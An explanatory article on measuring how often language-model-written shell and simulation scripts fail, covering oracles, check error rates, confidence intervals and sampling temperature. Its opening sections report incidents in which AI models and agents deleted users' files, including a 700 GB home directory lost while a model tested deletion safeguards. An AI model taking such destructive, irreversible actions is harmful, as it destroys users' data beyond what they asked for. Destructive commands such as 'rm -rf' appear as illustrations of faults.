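# Checking Scripts Written by Language Models Before They Run: Failure Rates, Sampling Settings and Review by a Second Model

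## What a correct script is and what a check can get wrong

Large language models write shell commands, configuration files and short programs, which people or other software then run. Such a script may delete old files, set up a web server or rename a thousand photographs. Sometimes a person reads it first. Increasingly, it is run by an agent, a model that issues commands in a loop, reads the results and decides on the next step. The script acts on real files, and some mistakes cannot be undone. Jucan (2026), in *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed that its model GPT-5.6 deleted users' files without authorisation, and that the company described the deletions as rare and as honest mistakes.

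A check is any step between writing a script and running it on the real system that can reject the script. It may be a program that scans the code for known faults, a second model that reviews it, or a trial run in an isolated copy of the system. Checks pass some bad scripts and reject some good ones, and counting either kind of error requires a definition of a correct script.

### One request, four faulty answers

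Take a routine request: delete the log files older than 30 days under a certain directory. The path of the directory sits in a shell variable, a named piece of text that the shell (the program that interprets commands on Linux and macOS) puts into the command before running it. If the variable has the name `LOG_DIR`, one line is enough:

```
find "${LOG_DIR:?}" -type f -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete
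```

The program `find` searches the directory and everything below it for ordinary files (`-type f`) whose names end in `.log` and that were last modified more than 30 days ago (`-mtime +30`), and deletes them. The characters `:?` make the command fail if the variable is empty.

Now leave out one quotation mark:

```
find "${LOG_DIR:?} -type f -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete
```

The shell looks for the end of the quoted text, reaches the end of the script instead, reports a syntax error and deletes nothing. This is about the mildest way to get the request wrong. (In a longer script it could be less mild. Bash, the usual Linux shell, reads and runs a script one command at a time, so it would already have carried out the lines above the fault.)

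Leaving out the plus sign is worse:

```
find "${LOG_DIR:?}" -type f -name '*.log' -mtime 30 -delete
```

`find` measures age in 24-hour periods and rounds down, according to the documentation from GNU, the free-software project whose version of `find` most Linux systems use. A file modified 30 days and 20 hours ago therefore has an age of 30. In the manual page, *find(1)*, a bare number means exactly that number and a plus sign means more than it. So `-mtime 30` selects files between 30 and 31 days old, while `-mtime +30` selects files at least 31 days old. The faulty line therefore deletes none of the files it should, deletes a day's worth of files it should not, and reports no error. If it ran once a day, it would appear to work, because it would delete each new log at 30 days old, but the old backlog would remain. A script that runs to the end without reporting an error but leaves the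 wrong result is a silent failure.

The request itself is ambiguous. In everyday speech, a file 30 days and 20 hours old is "older than 30 days", so the right test would be `-mtime +29`. The example instead counts age in whole days, as `find` does. Anyone measuring correctness has to choose between such readings beforehand.

The next version passes the file names to a second program, `xargs`, which builds the deletion commands:

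```
find "${LOG_DIR:?}" -type f -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -print | xargs rm -f
```

By default, `xargs` splits its input into names at white space. GNU's *Deleting Files*, a tutorial on almost exactly this task, describes that default as "almost useless for handling arbitrary data". The splitting does no harm if the names contain no white space, but an old file named `app copy.log` reaches `rm` as two names, one ending in `app` and the other just `copy.log`. Probably neither exists, and the option `-f` suppresses the error message, so the old log survives and the script ends normally. But if the directory from which the script runs contains a `copy.log` from this morning, `rm` deletes that file. The script can avoid this by separating the names with a null character, which no file name can contain (`-print0` together with `xargs -0`), or by letting `find` delete the files.

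The last version also works perfectly, until the variable is empty:

```
find "$LOG_DIR/" -type f -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete
```

If `LOG_DIR` is empty, only the slash remains, which means the root of the file system. The search then covers the whole machine and removes every old `.log` file that the user has permission to remove. People made this mistake long before language models did. A start-up script for Steam, the game store, contained the line `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`, and CIO's *Scary Steam for Linux bug erases all the personal files* reports that users who had apparently moved their Steam directory lost their own files. *SC2115*, a documentation page for ShellCheck, a program that checks shell scripts for faults, recommends the `:?` used in the correct version. This remedy applies even when the line that sets the variable looks obviously right, because the system can fail to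 start the command that supplies the value.

### Levels of correctness

These faults violate different requirements. A script first has to parse, which the version with the missing quotation mark does not. Then it has to run. `-mtime +30d` parses, and the `find` on a Mac accepts it, but GNU `find` rejects the argument and stops. A script is correct if it brings about the required final state, here a directory without log files 31 or more days old, and makes no unwanted change. It must do this with the file names, variables and programs in the real environment.

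Scores for these levels differ in practice. In *BashCoder-R1*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Bash and tested it on 952 automation tasks. On the 179 tasks that called for a script of several lines, 95% of its answers parsed and 94% passed the functional tests, but only 79% met the robustness criterion, which is based on ShellCheck, and 73% passed everything. So about one script in five passed the functional tests but failed another check. A ShellCheck warning is a sign of fragility, not proof of a fault, and some of those scripts would never go wrong in use. The gap still matters, as the `xargs` version of the log script shows.

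Running without an error is poor evidence that a script did the right thing. In *QuoteBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 56 small Bash tasks full of awkward quotation marks and file names, and judged each answer by the exact final state, with no stray files allowed. Between 23.4% and 47.0% of the failing runs still ended with exit status zero, which signals success. The tasks focus on quoting problems, so this range may not hold for scripts in general, but the reason for it does apply more widely. For example, `find` returns zero when it processes its files without errors, even if they were the wrong files.

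A test usually checks for the requested changes, so it can easily miss unwanted ones. `find` processes its arguments from left to right, and the developers warn in *find(1)* that putting `-delete` first makes it try to delete everything below the starting point. If `-delete` came first in the log script, the script would delete the old logs, as requested, along with every other file in the directory. It would still pass a test that checked only whether the old logs were gone.

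Even the "correct" line at the top can fail in the real environment. Suppose an administrator has moved the logs to a larger disk and left a symbolic link to them at the old path. By default, GNU `find` does not follow symbolic links. Because the link is not an ordinary file, the command deletes nothing and exits with zero. The option `-H` makes `find` follow a link given on the command line, as does the trailing slash that was dangerous with an empty variable. Links can also cause a script to delete files outside the intended folder. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns a similar Windows feature, the junction, which makes one folder appear inside another.

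The environment includes the command path, which is the series of programs a command passes through between the model's output and the shell that runs it. If an agent's software pastes the log command, unaltered, between double quotes to send it to a remote server, the local shell fills in `LOG_DIR` before the command leaves, and the server receives a path that belongs to the wrong machine. Li and colleagues replayed identical commands with and without one such extra layer. With the layer, success fell by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points in all eight model configurations. Proper escaping at the point of insertion restored every original outcome, so a careful builder can avoid this fault. Differences between GNU/Linux and macOS had a smaller effect, at most 3.6 points for six configurations and 7.1 to 12.5 points for the other two.

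Testing a script in the real environment is itself dangerous. The developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable for a script to clean up the temporary files that agents leave behind. The model started a new copy of itself to review the deletion code, and Anthropic's software switched the work to an older model, Opus 4.8, which continued the safety test. As a result, Guillemot lost 700 GB of data and a week's work. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a "variable collision".

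### Why the same request gives different scripts

A model writes a script token by token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The draw then becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next step. Suppose that after `-mtime` the model gives 95% to the plus sign and 5% to a bare number. One script in twenty will then carry the silent fault, from the same model and the same request. (The figures are invented. A setting called temperature makes such unlikely tokens more or less likely.)

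Li and colleagues saw this variation when they drew three further answers for eight of their tasks, using two models and two forms of the instruction. The text differed in 19 of the 32 combinations of task, model and instruction. Different texts can be equally correct, and there are many good ways to write the log script. But one correct answer is little evidence that the next will be correct, so one has to measure the rate of correct answers.

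### Errors that remain after a check

Measuring a rate requires an oracle, which is whatever decides whether a script counts as correct in that measurement. It may be a set of tests, a comparison of final states or an expert. For the log script, a reasonable oracle would set up a directory containing logs 10, 30.5 and 45 days old, another 45-day-old log with a space in its name, and an old file that is not a log. It would also place an old log outside the directory. It would then run the script once with the variable set and once with it empty, and compare the files that are left with those that should be left. Without the file name that contains a space, it would judge the `xargs` version correct.

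An oracle therefore also needs testing. Li and colleagues corrupted correct final states in 197 ways, for instance by adding a stray file or restoring one that should have been deleted, and confirmed that their validators rejected every corrupted state. They acknowledge that the validators may still miss other errors.

Three rates describe what happens when scripts meet a check:

- the failure rate *f* is the share of generated scripts that the oracle finds incorrect, on one attempt each;
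- the false acceptance rate *a* is the share of incorrect scripts that the check lets through;
- the false rejection rate *r* is the share of correct scripts that the check refuses.

What a user wants to know is none of these. It is the chance that a script is wrong given that the check has accepted it. Incorrect scripts that get through make up *f* · *a* of all scripts. Correct ones that get through make up (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*). The share of accepted scripts that are still wrong is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

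$$\frac{f \cdot a}{f \cdot a + (1-f)(1-r)}$$

If 10,000 scripts have *f* = 10% and *r* = 4%, values chosen for illustration rather than measured, then 1,000 scripts are incorrect and the check accepts 8,640 of the 9,000 correct ones. If *a* is 1%, the check also accepts 10 incorrect scripts, which are about 0.12% of the 8,650 it accepts. If *a* is 25%, it accepts 250 incorrect scripts, and their share rises to about 2.8%, even though the check still rejects most incorrect scripts. An *a* of 25% is plausible for a crude check. A check that used only the exit status from a trial run of the QuoteBench answers would have had a false acceptance rate between 23.4% and 47.0%.

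The false rejection rate barely affects these results. Raising *r* from 4% to 20% in the first case increases the share of wrong scripts among the accepted ones from 0.12% to 0.14%. It has a larger effect on the refusals. With *a* at 1% and *r* at 4%, the check refuses 990 incorrect scripts and 360 correct ones, so about 27% of its refusals are false alarms. That proportion grows as models improve. At a failure rate of 1%, the same check would refuse 99 incorrect scripts and 396 correct ones, so four in five refusals would be false alarms. People who see that many false alarms tend to start approving scripts without examining them.

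A check's false acceptance rate, *a*, depends on which faults the scripts contain. The shell's parser always stops the log script with the missing quotation mark and never stops the other three faulty versions. Its false acceptance rate would be 0% on a test set of only syntax errors, 75% on a set with the four faults in equal numbers, and 100% on the output of a model that no longer makes syntax errors. So the formula holds only if *a* and *r* are measured on scripts like those the check will be used on. The formula also counts every wrong script as one error, whether the script leaves some old logs on the disk or deletes logs across the whole machine.

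## Measuring how often generated scripts fail

The formula requires a value for the failure rate *f*. A published benchmark gives the rate for its own tasks, model settings and oracle, but the rate can differ greatly for other work. Anyone who plans to run generated scripts regularly should therefore measure *f* on their own tasks.

### The procedure

An administrator who wants a model to write clean-up jobs can estimate how often it will fail by testing it on a random sample of real requests for such jobs, including the dull ones. Hard or unusual tasks are useful for comparing models, but they give a poor estimate of the failure rate in daily use. Li and colleagues, for instance, chose the tasks in QuoteBench to cover the quoting faults they had found in 86 incidents from their own agent sessions and in 17 public bug reports, and they warn that their results do not show how common such faults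 are. It also helps to use unpublished tasks, since a model may have seen published ones in training. When Li and colleagues tested two models on 42 tasks that they kept private, each model passed 92.9%, close to its score on the public set, so memorised answers probably contributed little to the public scores.

The next step is to hold the set-up fixed: the exact model version, the full prompt, the sampling settings and the command path. Many hosted models also have an effort setting, which controls how much reasoning text the model produces before it answers. In one QuoteBench condition, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 succeeded on 39.3% of the tasks at its lowest effort and 94.6% at its highest. If the setting is left out, the provider's default applies, and defaults differ between providers. Providers can also change a model without changing its name, so the date should be recorded too.

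Li and colleagues inspected the code of six public agent systems and found that they run commands in different ways. OpenAI's Codex passes the command to a new shell as a string, LangChain writes it to the input of a running shell, and AutoGen saves it in a temporary file and runs the file. OpenHands splits the command into words and starts the program without a shell, so a pipe or a wildcard reaches the program as ordinary text.

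The next step is to generate several scripts for each task and count every one. Counting only the best script for each task would instead measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* scripts is correct. Each script needs a fresh copy of the environment. If the first script has already deleted the old logs, a second one that does nothing will also appear to succeed. QuoteBench runs every command in a new directory, inside a container without network access, and stops it after 15 seconds. The oracle then checks the state the script leaves behind.

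### How much a sample can show

Suppose that 6 of 100 independent scripts fail. The estimate of *f* is 6%, but a model with a true rate of 4% or 10% could easily produce the same count. The result should therefore come with an interval, and a common choice is the one named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. At the 95% level, it contains every value of *f* that lies within *z* = 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from *f* itself. If the observed share is $\hat f$ and there are *n* scripts, the two ends of the interval are

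$$\frac{\hat f + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat f(1-\hat f)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 6 failures in 100, this gives roughly 3% to 12%.

If none of *n* independent scripts fails, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For example, with a true failure rate of *f*, the chance that 100 scripts all succeed is (1 − *f*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *f* is 2.95%. A run of 100 successes is therefore still consistent with a failure rate of about 3%. Showing that *f* is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 scripts without a failure.

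Both calculations assume that the scripts are independent, but scripts written for the same task are not independent. In *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026) had models write scripts in the input language of LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. Each model wrote ten scripts for each of three tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten correct scripts for the first task, ten for the second and none for the third. If those 30 scripts were independent, 20 successes would put the success rate between 49% and 81%. But there were only three tasks, and a fourth could easily have produced ten correct scripts or none.

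A standard correction divides the number of scripts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of scripts per task and *ρ* is the correlation between them, which is 0 if the task makes no difference and 1 if scripts for the same task always succeed or fail together. With ten scripts for each of ten tasks and *ρ* = 0.5, the 100 scripts give about as much information as 18 independent ones, and an observed failure rate of 6% is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 26%. A hundred tasks with one script each would give a narrower interval for the same number of runs. Two or three scripts per task are still useful because they separate the tasks that a model always fails from those it sometimes fails.

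### Short Bash commands

QuoteBench follows most of this procedure, but its tasks are deliberately awkward. The 56 tasks fall into 14 families, such as writing files, renaming them, searching text and editing JSON (a text format that programs use to exchange data). Each family has one harmless version and three with difficult text or file names. One task asks for a file whose text includes the word `date` between backticks. If a script puts that text between ordinary double quotes, the shell runs the program `date` and writes today's date into the file instead. The model has to answer with a single command and gets no chance to correct it.

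Li and colleagues collected 4,368 such answers from six hosted models, with three attempts per task at every effort setting, and ran them directly in a shell. The tasks were meant to provoke failures, and failure rates ranged from 0.7% for Claude Fable 5 to 4.6% for Opus 4.8.

In many agents, the model fills in the command field of a shell tool that the provider defines, rather than writing the command as plain text, and the agent's software reads it from that field. With these native tools, success ranged from 85.7% to 98.0%. Opus 4.8 gained 2.6 points, four other models lost between 0.8 and 3.8, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 10.0. None of these differences was statistically significant once Li and colleagues allowed for the small number of task families, and they call the comparison exploratory.

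In a small pilot, two models succeeded less often when they had to describe their changes as structured operations (25 of 36 attempts) than when they wrote ordinary shell commands (35 of 36). The most common fault was copying the markers around the requested text into the file.

The models in QuoteBench date from July 2026 or earlier, and developers have released stronger ones since. A failure rate of a few per cent is therefore probably a high estimate for today's best models, at least for commands of this length that reach the shell unaltered.

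### One more parser

These rates apply only if the commands reach the shell unaltered. When Li and colleagues replayed the commands through one extra, unescaped layer of double quotes, only 123 of the 415 that had succeeded when run directly still worked. Even on the harmless versions of the tasks, success fell by 28.6 to 57.1 points. Over a real SSH connection, the usual way to run commands on a remote machine, the loss was the same for seven of the eight model configurations and differed by one task for the eighth, so the effect is not an artefact of the test software.

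Li and colleagues then tested whether models could avoid the damage if they were told about the extra layer. They changed one sentence of the prompt to tell the models that the software would insert the answer between double quotes in an outer command, but gave no advice on escaping. The table shows the share of the 56 tasks on which each model succeeded at the default effort setting.

| Model | Direct path | Extra layer, model not told | Extra layer, model told |
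|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94.6% | 30.4% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 28.6% | 89.3% |
| Opus 5 | 96.4% | 30.4% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 25.0% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.4% | 28.6% | 58.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 26.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.6% | 19.6% | 14.3% |

Six of the eight models recovered between 30.4 and 60.7 points. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, gained nothing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost another 5.4 points. GPT-5.5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 each succeeded on all 56 tasks with the extra layer. But those scores come from one attempt per task at each model's best of several effort settings, and 56 successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of about 5%.

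The adaptation also depends on a correct prompt. When Li and colleagues took the answers GPT-5.6-sol had written for the extra layer and ran them without it, success fell to 55.4%. Adding instructions on how to escape helped mainly the mid-ranked models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 32 tasks to 46, while GPT-5.6-sol fell from 54 to 49. Escaping the command in software is still the better fix for a builder who controls the layer.

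Other layers can do the same damage. Six models lost between 51.8 and 66.1 points when the commands were pasted into a JSON message without escaping, but none when a proper JSON library was used. A failure rate therefore applies to a model and its command path together, and a rate measured on the direct path can be wrong by a factor of ten or more on another path.

### What the oracle lets through

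Most other published failure rates are higher than QuoteBench's, and they range from about 7% to nearly 100%. The tasks, the programming language, the age of the models and the strictness of the oracle all affect the rate, and strictness is the easiest to overlook.

Yu and colleagues tested their Bash model on BashBench, a set of 952 automation tasks. They also ran general-purpose models on it, generating one script per task with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. In the table, "tests" is the share of scripts that passed the functional tests, and "all" is the share that also parsed and drew no ShellCheck findings of any kind. A dash means there is no published result.

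| Model | Single-line, tests | Single-line, all | Multi-line, tests | Multi-line, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.9% | 20.3% | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93.0% | 30.7% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.9% | 48.8% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | – | – | 87.2% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | 90.5% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.0% | 38.4% | 92.2% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.0% | 43.7% | 89.4% | 20.1% |
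| Qwen3-32B | – | – | 36.3% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | 91.1% | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 93.0% | 65.3% | 89.4% | 60.9% |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same scripts have a failure rate of 9% by the tests alone and 44% by the stricter standard. The second figure overstates how often the scripts produce wrong results, because ShellCheck also reports style problems.

The first figure has problems too. On the single-line tasks, Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model from Meta, has exactly the same score as DeepSeek-V3.2. Yu and colleagues explain that the tests for 54 of the 773 tasks impose formatting or timing requirements that every model fails. The other 719 tasks make up 93.01% of the total, and several models have exactly that score. These models apparently passed all 719, so their 7% failure rate comes from the requirements in the other 54.

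In other places the tests look too lenient. Llama-3.2-1B passed 89.9% of the single-line tests although only 84.2% of its commands parsed, so at least 44 commands with a syntax error counted as functional. Either the tests accept commands that cannot run, or the text that was parsed differed slightly from the text that was tested. Something similar may explain the oddly low result for Qwen3-32B, where only 25% of the scripts parsed. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the tests and people reviewed all of them, so human review does not guarantee good tests.

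The same small models score far lower elsewhere. *Local LLMs for NL2Bash*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Jacobs, Lapon and Naessens, tested 22 open models that fit on a single graphics card. It used an existing set of 300 Bash tasks, most of which need only one command, and counted a task as solved if at least two of three attempts succeeded. With a plain prompt, Llama-3.2-3B solved 52% of the tasks and Llama-3.2-1B solved 21%, even though the models had three turns per attempt and could read their commands' output between turns. The best result for any model and prompt was 82%, from Qwen3-14B. The tasks differ from BashBench's, so the oracle does not account for the whole gap. Still, Llama-3.2-1B's drop from 90% to 21% is hard to explain if both sets of tests are equally strict.

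Jacobs and colleagues put much of their effort into the oracle. The earlier scoring method for these tasks checked only a few directories, so the command `ls; rm -rf /etc`, which lists the files in a directory and then deletes the system's configuration, would have received full marks on a task that only required a listing. They extended the checks to nearly the whole file system and to changes in ownership and permissions, and found 18 tasks whose earlier scores were invalid. They also excluded 12 tasks that could not be scored with the oracle because the two reference solutions contradicted each other or produced nothing to compare.

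When a task asks for printed output, the oracle converts the output and the reference output into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and accepts the answer if their similarity is above a cut-off. Earlier researchers had set the cut-off using wrong answers from unrelated tasks, which are easy to reject. Jacobs and colleagues wrote more realistic wrong answers, such as a command that deletes every file in a directory when the task mentions only text files. With these, the best cut-off for the embedding model then in use rose to 0.92, while the earlier work had used 0.75. If the cut-off is too low, the oracle accepts wrong answers and the measured failure rate is lower than the true one.

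### Harder tasks and newer models

In the LAMMPS experiment, Holbrook and colleagues checked 240 scripts in stages. Eight models had each made ten attempts at each of the three tasks. A program first rewrote each script in a standard form, and a parser checked its grammar. The simulator then ran it for only ten steps to save time. Finally, the researchers compared the physical settings, such as temperatures, dimensions and time steps, with a checklist.

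Of the 150 scripts from five models released in 2024 and 2025, 111 parsed, 48 ran at the first attempt and 41 were correct. Of the 90 scripts from three models released in 2026, 82 parsed, 50 ran and 41 were correct. The share of correct scripts rose from 27% to 46%. Experts checked only the older group by hand, so the 46% figure is less certain.

Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, often placed one command before the line that creates the simulated space, and only 8 of its 30 scripts ran. Seven were correct, the same number as for GPT-4o from 2024. Claude Opus 4.7, released a month after GPT-5.4, wrote 20 correct scripts.

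The task mattered even more than the model. For the first task, an aluminium crystal at room temperature, the models wrote 58 correct scripts out of 80. For the second, a nickel crystal heated from 300 to 2,500 kelvin, they wrote 23. The third task was a niobium projectile hitting a target at 2 km/s, and only one script in 80 was correct, from GPT-5. This task required the models to work out consistent sizes, gaps and units. LAMMPS read speeds in ångströms per picosecond, so the correct value for 2 km/s was 20, but many scripts used 2000, which is a hundred times too fast.

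Some of the scripts counted as failures were almost correct. The most common error was in the lines that specify the forces between atoms, where a script might contain `eam` instead of `eam/alloy`. When Holbrook and colleagues replaced those lines with a dummy, another 39 scripts ran. Someone who knows LAMMPS could fix such a script in a minute.

Rates for a single attempt may also understate what an agent can do with tools. In a small demonstration, Holbrook and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 call the parser and the ten-step run while writing scripts. Five of the six scripts were correct, including Opus's script for the projectile. The first drafts had already passed these checks with few errors, so it is hard to tell how much the tools contributed. The sixth script, from Sonnet, made the simulated system 3.3 times too large in each direction but still passed every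 automatic stage.

### Failures without an error message

Wrong results that look right are more common in some kinds of work than in others. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (Uddin, 2026) studied safety calculations for building sites. A language model wrote 150 requests in the voices of a safety manager, a foreman and a worker, and three inexpensive models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each wrote a Python script for every request. In one example, a foreman asked whether some scaffold planks would hold two men. The script compared a load of 360 pounds with an invented plank strength of 500 pounds and printed that the planks were safe, although US rules require a scaffold to carry four times the intended load.

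Of the 450 scripts, 384 (85.3%) ran without an error. Of those 384, 174 contained wrong safety logic, a silent failure rate of 45.3% (95% interval 40.3% to 50.4%). GPT-4o mini had both the highest share of scripts that ran (94.7%) and the highest silent failure rate (56.3%).

These figures do not apply to current models or to most other tasks. The three models were small and already old. Their prompt also included an instruction to fill in realistic values for any missing information, when a careful programmer would have asked for it. The oracle was another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which judged the scripts without the text of the regulations. Two software developers graded 90 of the scripts and largely agreed with it, but neither was a safety specialist. The oracle judged the reasoning as well as the result. One script correctly reported that a guardrail was too weak, but only because its invented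 worker was heavy. An oracle that checked only the printed verdict would have passed this script, but Uddin counted it as a silent failure.

The next table sorts the scripts from three of the studies by outcome. Its last column gives the share of wrong scripts among those that ended without an error. Both QuoteBench rows are for Linux, and their shares assume that successful commands returned exit status zero. The LAMMPS errors include scripts that the parser rejected.

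| Scripts | Total | Correct | Failed with an error | Failed silently | Wrong among those without an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuoteBench, direct path | 4,368 | 4,252 | 75 | 41 | 1.0% |
| QuoteBench, native tools | 4,368 | 4,146 | 170 | 52 | 1.2% |
| LAMMPS, models from 2024–25 | 150 | 41 | 102 | 7 | 14.6% |
| LAMMPS, models from 2026 | 90 | 41 | 40 | 9 | 18.0% |
| Construction safety | 450 | 210 | 66 | 174 | 45.3% |

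In QuoteBench, 41 of the failures on the direct path, or 35%, were silent. Still, only about 1% of the commands that returned zero were wrong, mostly because so few commands failed at all.

A run without errors is better evidence that a script is correct in some programs than in others. Of the older models' LAMMPS scripts, 73% were wrong overall, but only 15% of those that ran without errors were wrong, because the simulator rejects most faulty input. For the construction scripts, the share that were wrong fell only from 53% overall to 45% among those that ran without errors, because Python cannot detect that a safety factor is missing.

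The programming language has a similar effect. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) classified 86,726 failures by seven models on programming-contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. In 52,669 cases the program could not be compiled into a runnable form, and in the other 34,057 it stopped with an error while running. The collection leaves out programs that gave a wrong answer or ran out of time, so it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. It also lacks the newest models.

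More than half of the C++ programs that did not compile lacked a line to load a standard library, which is an elementary mistake. Its frequency varied greatly by model. The open model GPT-oss-120b made it once in C++, while Qwen2.5-14B made it 1,331 times. Removing the error often did not make the program work. After the models had seen the message about a missing library, 12.4% of the programs passed all their tests, while 68.0% no longer had that error but still failed.

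The programming language affects which faults become visible. One example is overflow, which occurs when the result of a calculation is too large for the variable that should hold it. Overflows made up about 44% of the runtime errors in Rust but only 4% to 6% in C, C++ and Java. Nogueira and colleagues attribute the difference to Rust's debug mode, which checks for overflow and stops the program. In the other three languages, the program usually continues with a wrong number and may well finish without an error.

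## How temperature changes the failure rate of a single script

A failure rate applies only to the sampling settings used to measure it. Temperature, the best known of these settings, has little effect between 0 and 1 on how often a single script is correct, although the usual advice is to keep it low for code. Above 1, it can make an agent produce nonsense, depending on which truncation rule removes the unlikely tokens. Several of the strongest models no longer accept a temperature setting.

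### From scores to probabilities

The token probabilities come from scores that the model computes at each step. The software divides these scores by the temperature *T* and converts the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$P_k = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{s_i/T}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score of token *k*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For a vocabulary of only three tokens, with the scores 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

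| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Tokens keep the same ranking by probability at every temperature. As *T* approaches 0, the probability of the top token approaches 1. The model's scores are divided by *T*, which is impossible when *T* is 0, so software uses greedy decoding at that setting.

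The ratio between two tokens' probabilities at temperature *T* is their ratio at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/*T*. If a model at temperature 1 writes `-mtime +30` with a probability of 95% and the faulty `-mtime 30` with 5%, the ratio is 19 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the ratio is 361 to 1, and about one script in 360 has the fault. At temperature 2 the ratio is 4.4 to 1, and nearly one script in five has the fault.

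Small risks per token add up over a whole script. If each of 300 tokens carries a 0.1% risk of ruining the script, the chance of a clean script is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. At 1% per token, it is only 5%. This assumes that the risks are independent and that nothing repairs a bad token. In practice, one bad token can lead to others, but an agent that receives an error message can often fix the command and carry on.

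The risk also varies from token to token. In *Hot or Cold?* (2024), Zhu, Li and colleagues found that a program's hard-to-predict tokens appear mainly at the beginning of a code block. Their method, which raises the temperature for these tokens and lowers it for easier ones, scored better than existing sampling methods on two sets of programming problems.

### Removing the unlikely tokens

Temperatures above 1 are risky mainly because vocabularies are large. Suppose a model gives 99.9% probability to the right token and divides the remaining 0.1% equally among 100,000 wrong ones. These percentages are invented, but the vocabulary size is realistic. At temperature 1, the model draws a wrong token 0.1% of the time. This rises to 6.6% at temperature 1.3, 32% at 1.5 and 91% at 2. Each wrong token is still very unlikely at temperature 2, but together they are far more likely than the right one.

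A truncation rule removes unlikely tokens before the draw, and the software then rescales the probabilities of the rest. Four rules are enough to follow most of the research:

- Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, for example 50.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, for example 0.9.
- Min-p keeps every token that has at least a certain fraction of the top token's probability, for example a tenth.
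- Top-nσ works on the scores. It keeps every token whose score lies within *n* standard deviations of the highest score, where the standard deviation is that of all the scores in the vocabulary.

The result can depend on whether the software applies the temperature before or after the truncation rule. In the three-token example at temperature 1, top-p with *p* = 0.9 keeps the first two tokens, whose probabilities add up to 0.91. If the software first applies a temperature of 2, those two add up to 0.81, so the rule also keeps the third token, which has a probability of 0.19. If the software truncates first, it drops the third token, and the temperature only changes how the probability is split between the other two, to 0.62 and 0.38.

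By default, vLLM, SGLang and Hugging Face's library, all widely used programs for running open models, apply temperature before truncating, while llama.cpp, which is popular on personal computers, truncates first. The same temperature and truncation settings can therefore produce different scripts in different programs.

Top-nσ keeps the same tokens whether temperature is applied before or after it, because dividing all the scores by *T* also divides the distances between them and their standard deviation by *T*. The scores 2, 1 and 0 have a standard deviation of 0.82, so with *n* = 1 the cut-off is 1.18 and only the first token stays. At temperature 2 the scores become 1, 0.5 and 0 and the cut-off falls to 0.59, so still only the first token stays.

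Top-k also keeps the same tokens at every temperature, but it always keeps 50, even where only a closing quotation mark is correct. In the example with 100,000 wrong tokens, top-k would keep 49 of them. At temperature 2, those 49 would have a combined probability of about 0.5%, and only 23% of 300-token scripts would contain none of them.

### What happens to coding agents above temperature 1

Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, compared these rules on 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For part of this work, they used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports and similar requests from public software projects. An agent works on each request with shell commands and edits, and succeeds if its changes pass the project's tests.

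The table shows how many of 100 issues the small model Qwen3.5-9B resolved under each rule. It also shows the median number of tokens that each rule kept per step, which Roush and colleagues recorded while ten other models wrote stories. They applied temperature before each rule. The two newer rules in the table are Top-H, which limits how spread out the probabilities of the remaining tokens can be, and P-less, which keeps each token whose probability is at least the chance that two random draws give the same token.

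| Rule | Tokens kept, *T* = 1 | *T* = 1.5 | *T* = 2 | Issues resolved, *T* = 1 | *T* = 1.5 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | all | all | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, 50 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 37 | 3 | 0 |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 2 | 41,508 | 89,581 | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| Top-H, 0.4 | 1 | 10 | 54 | 33 | 25 | 0 |
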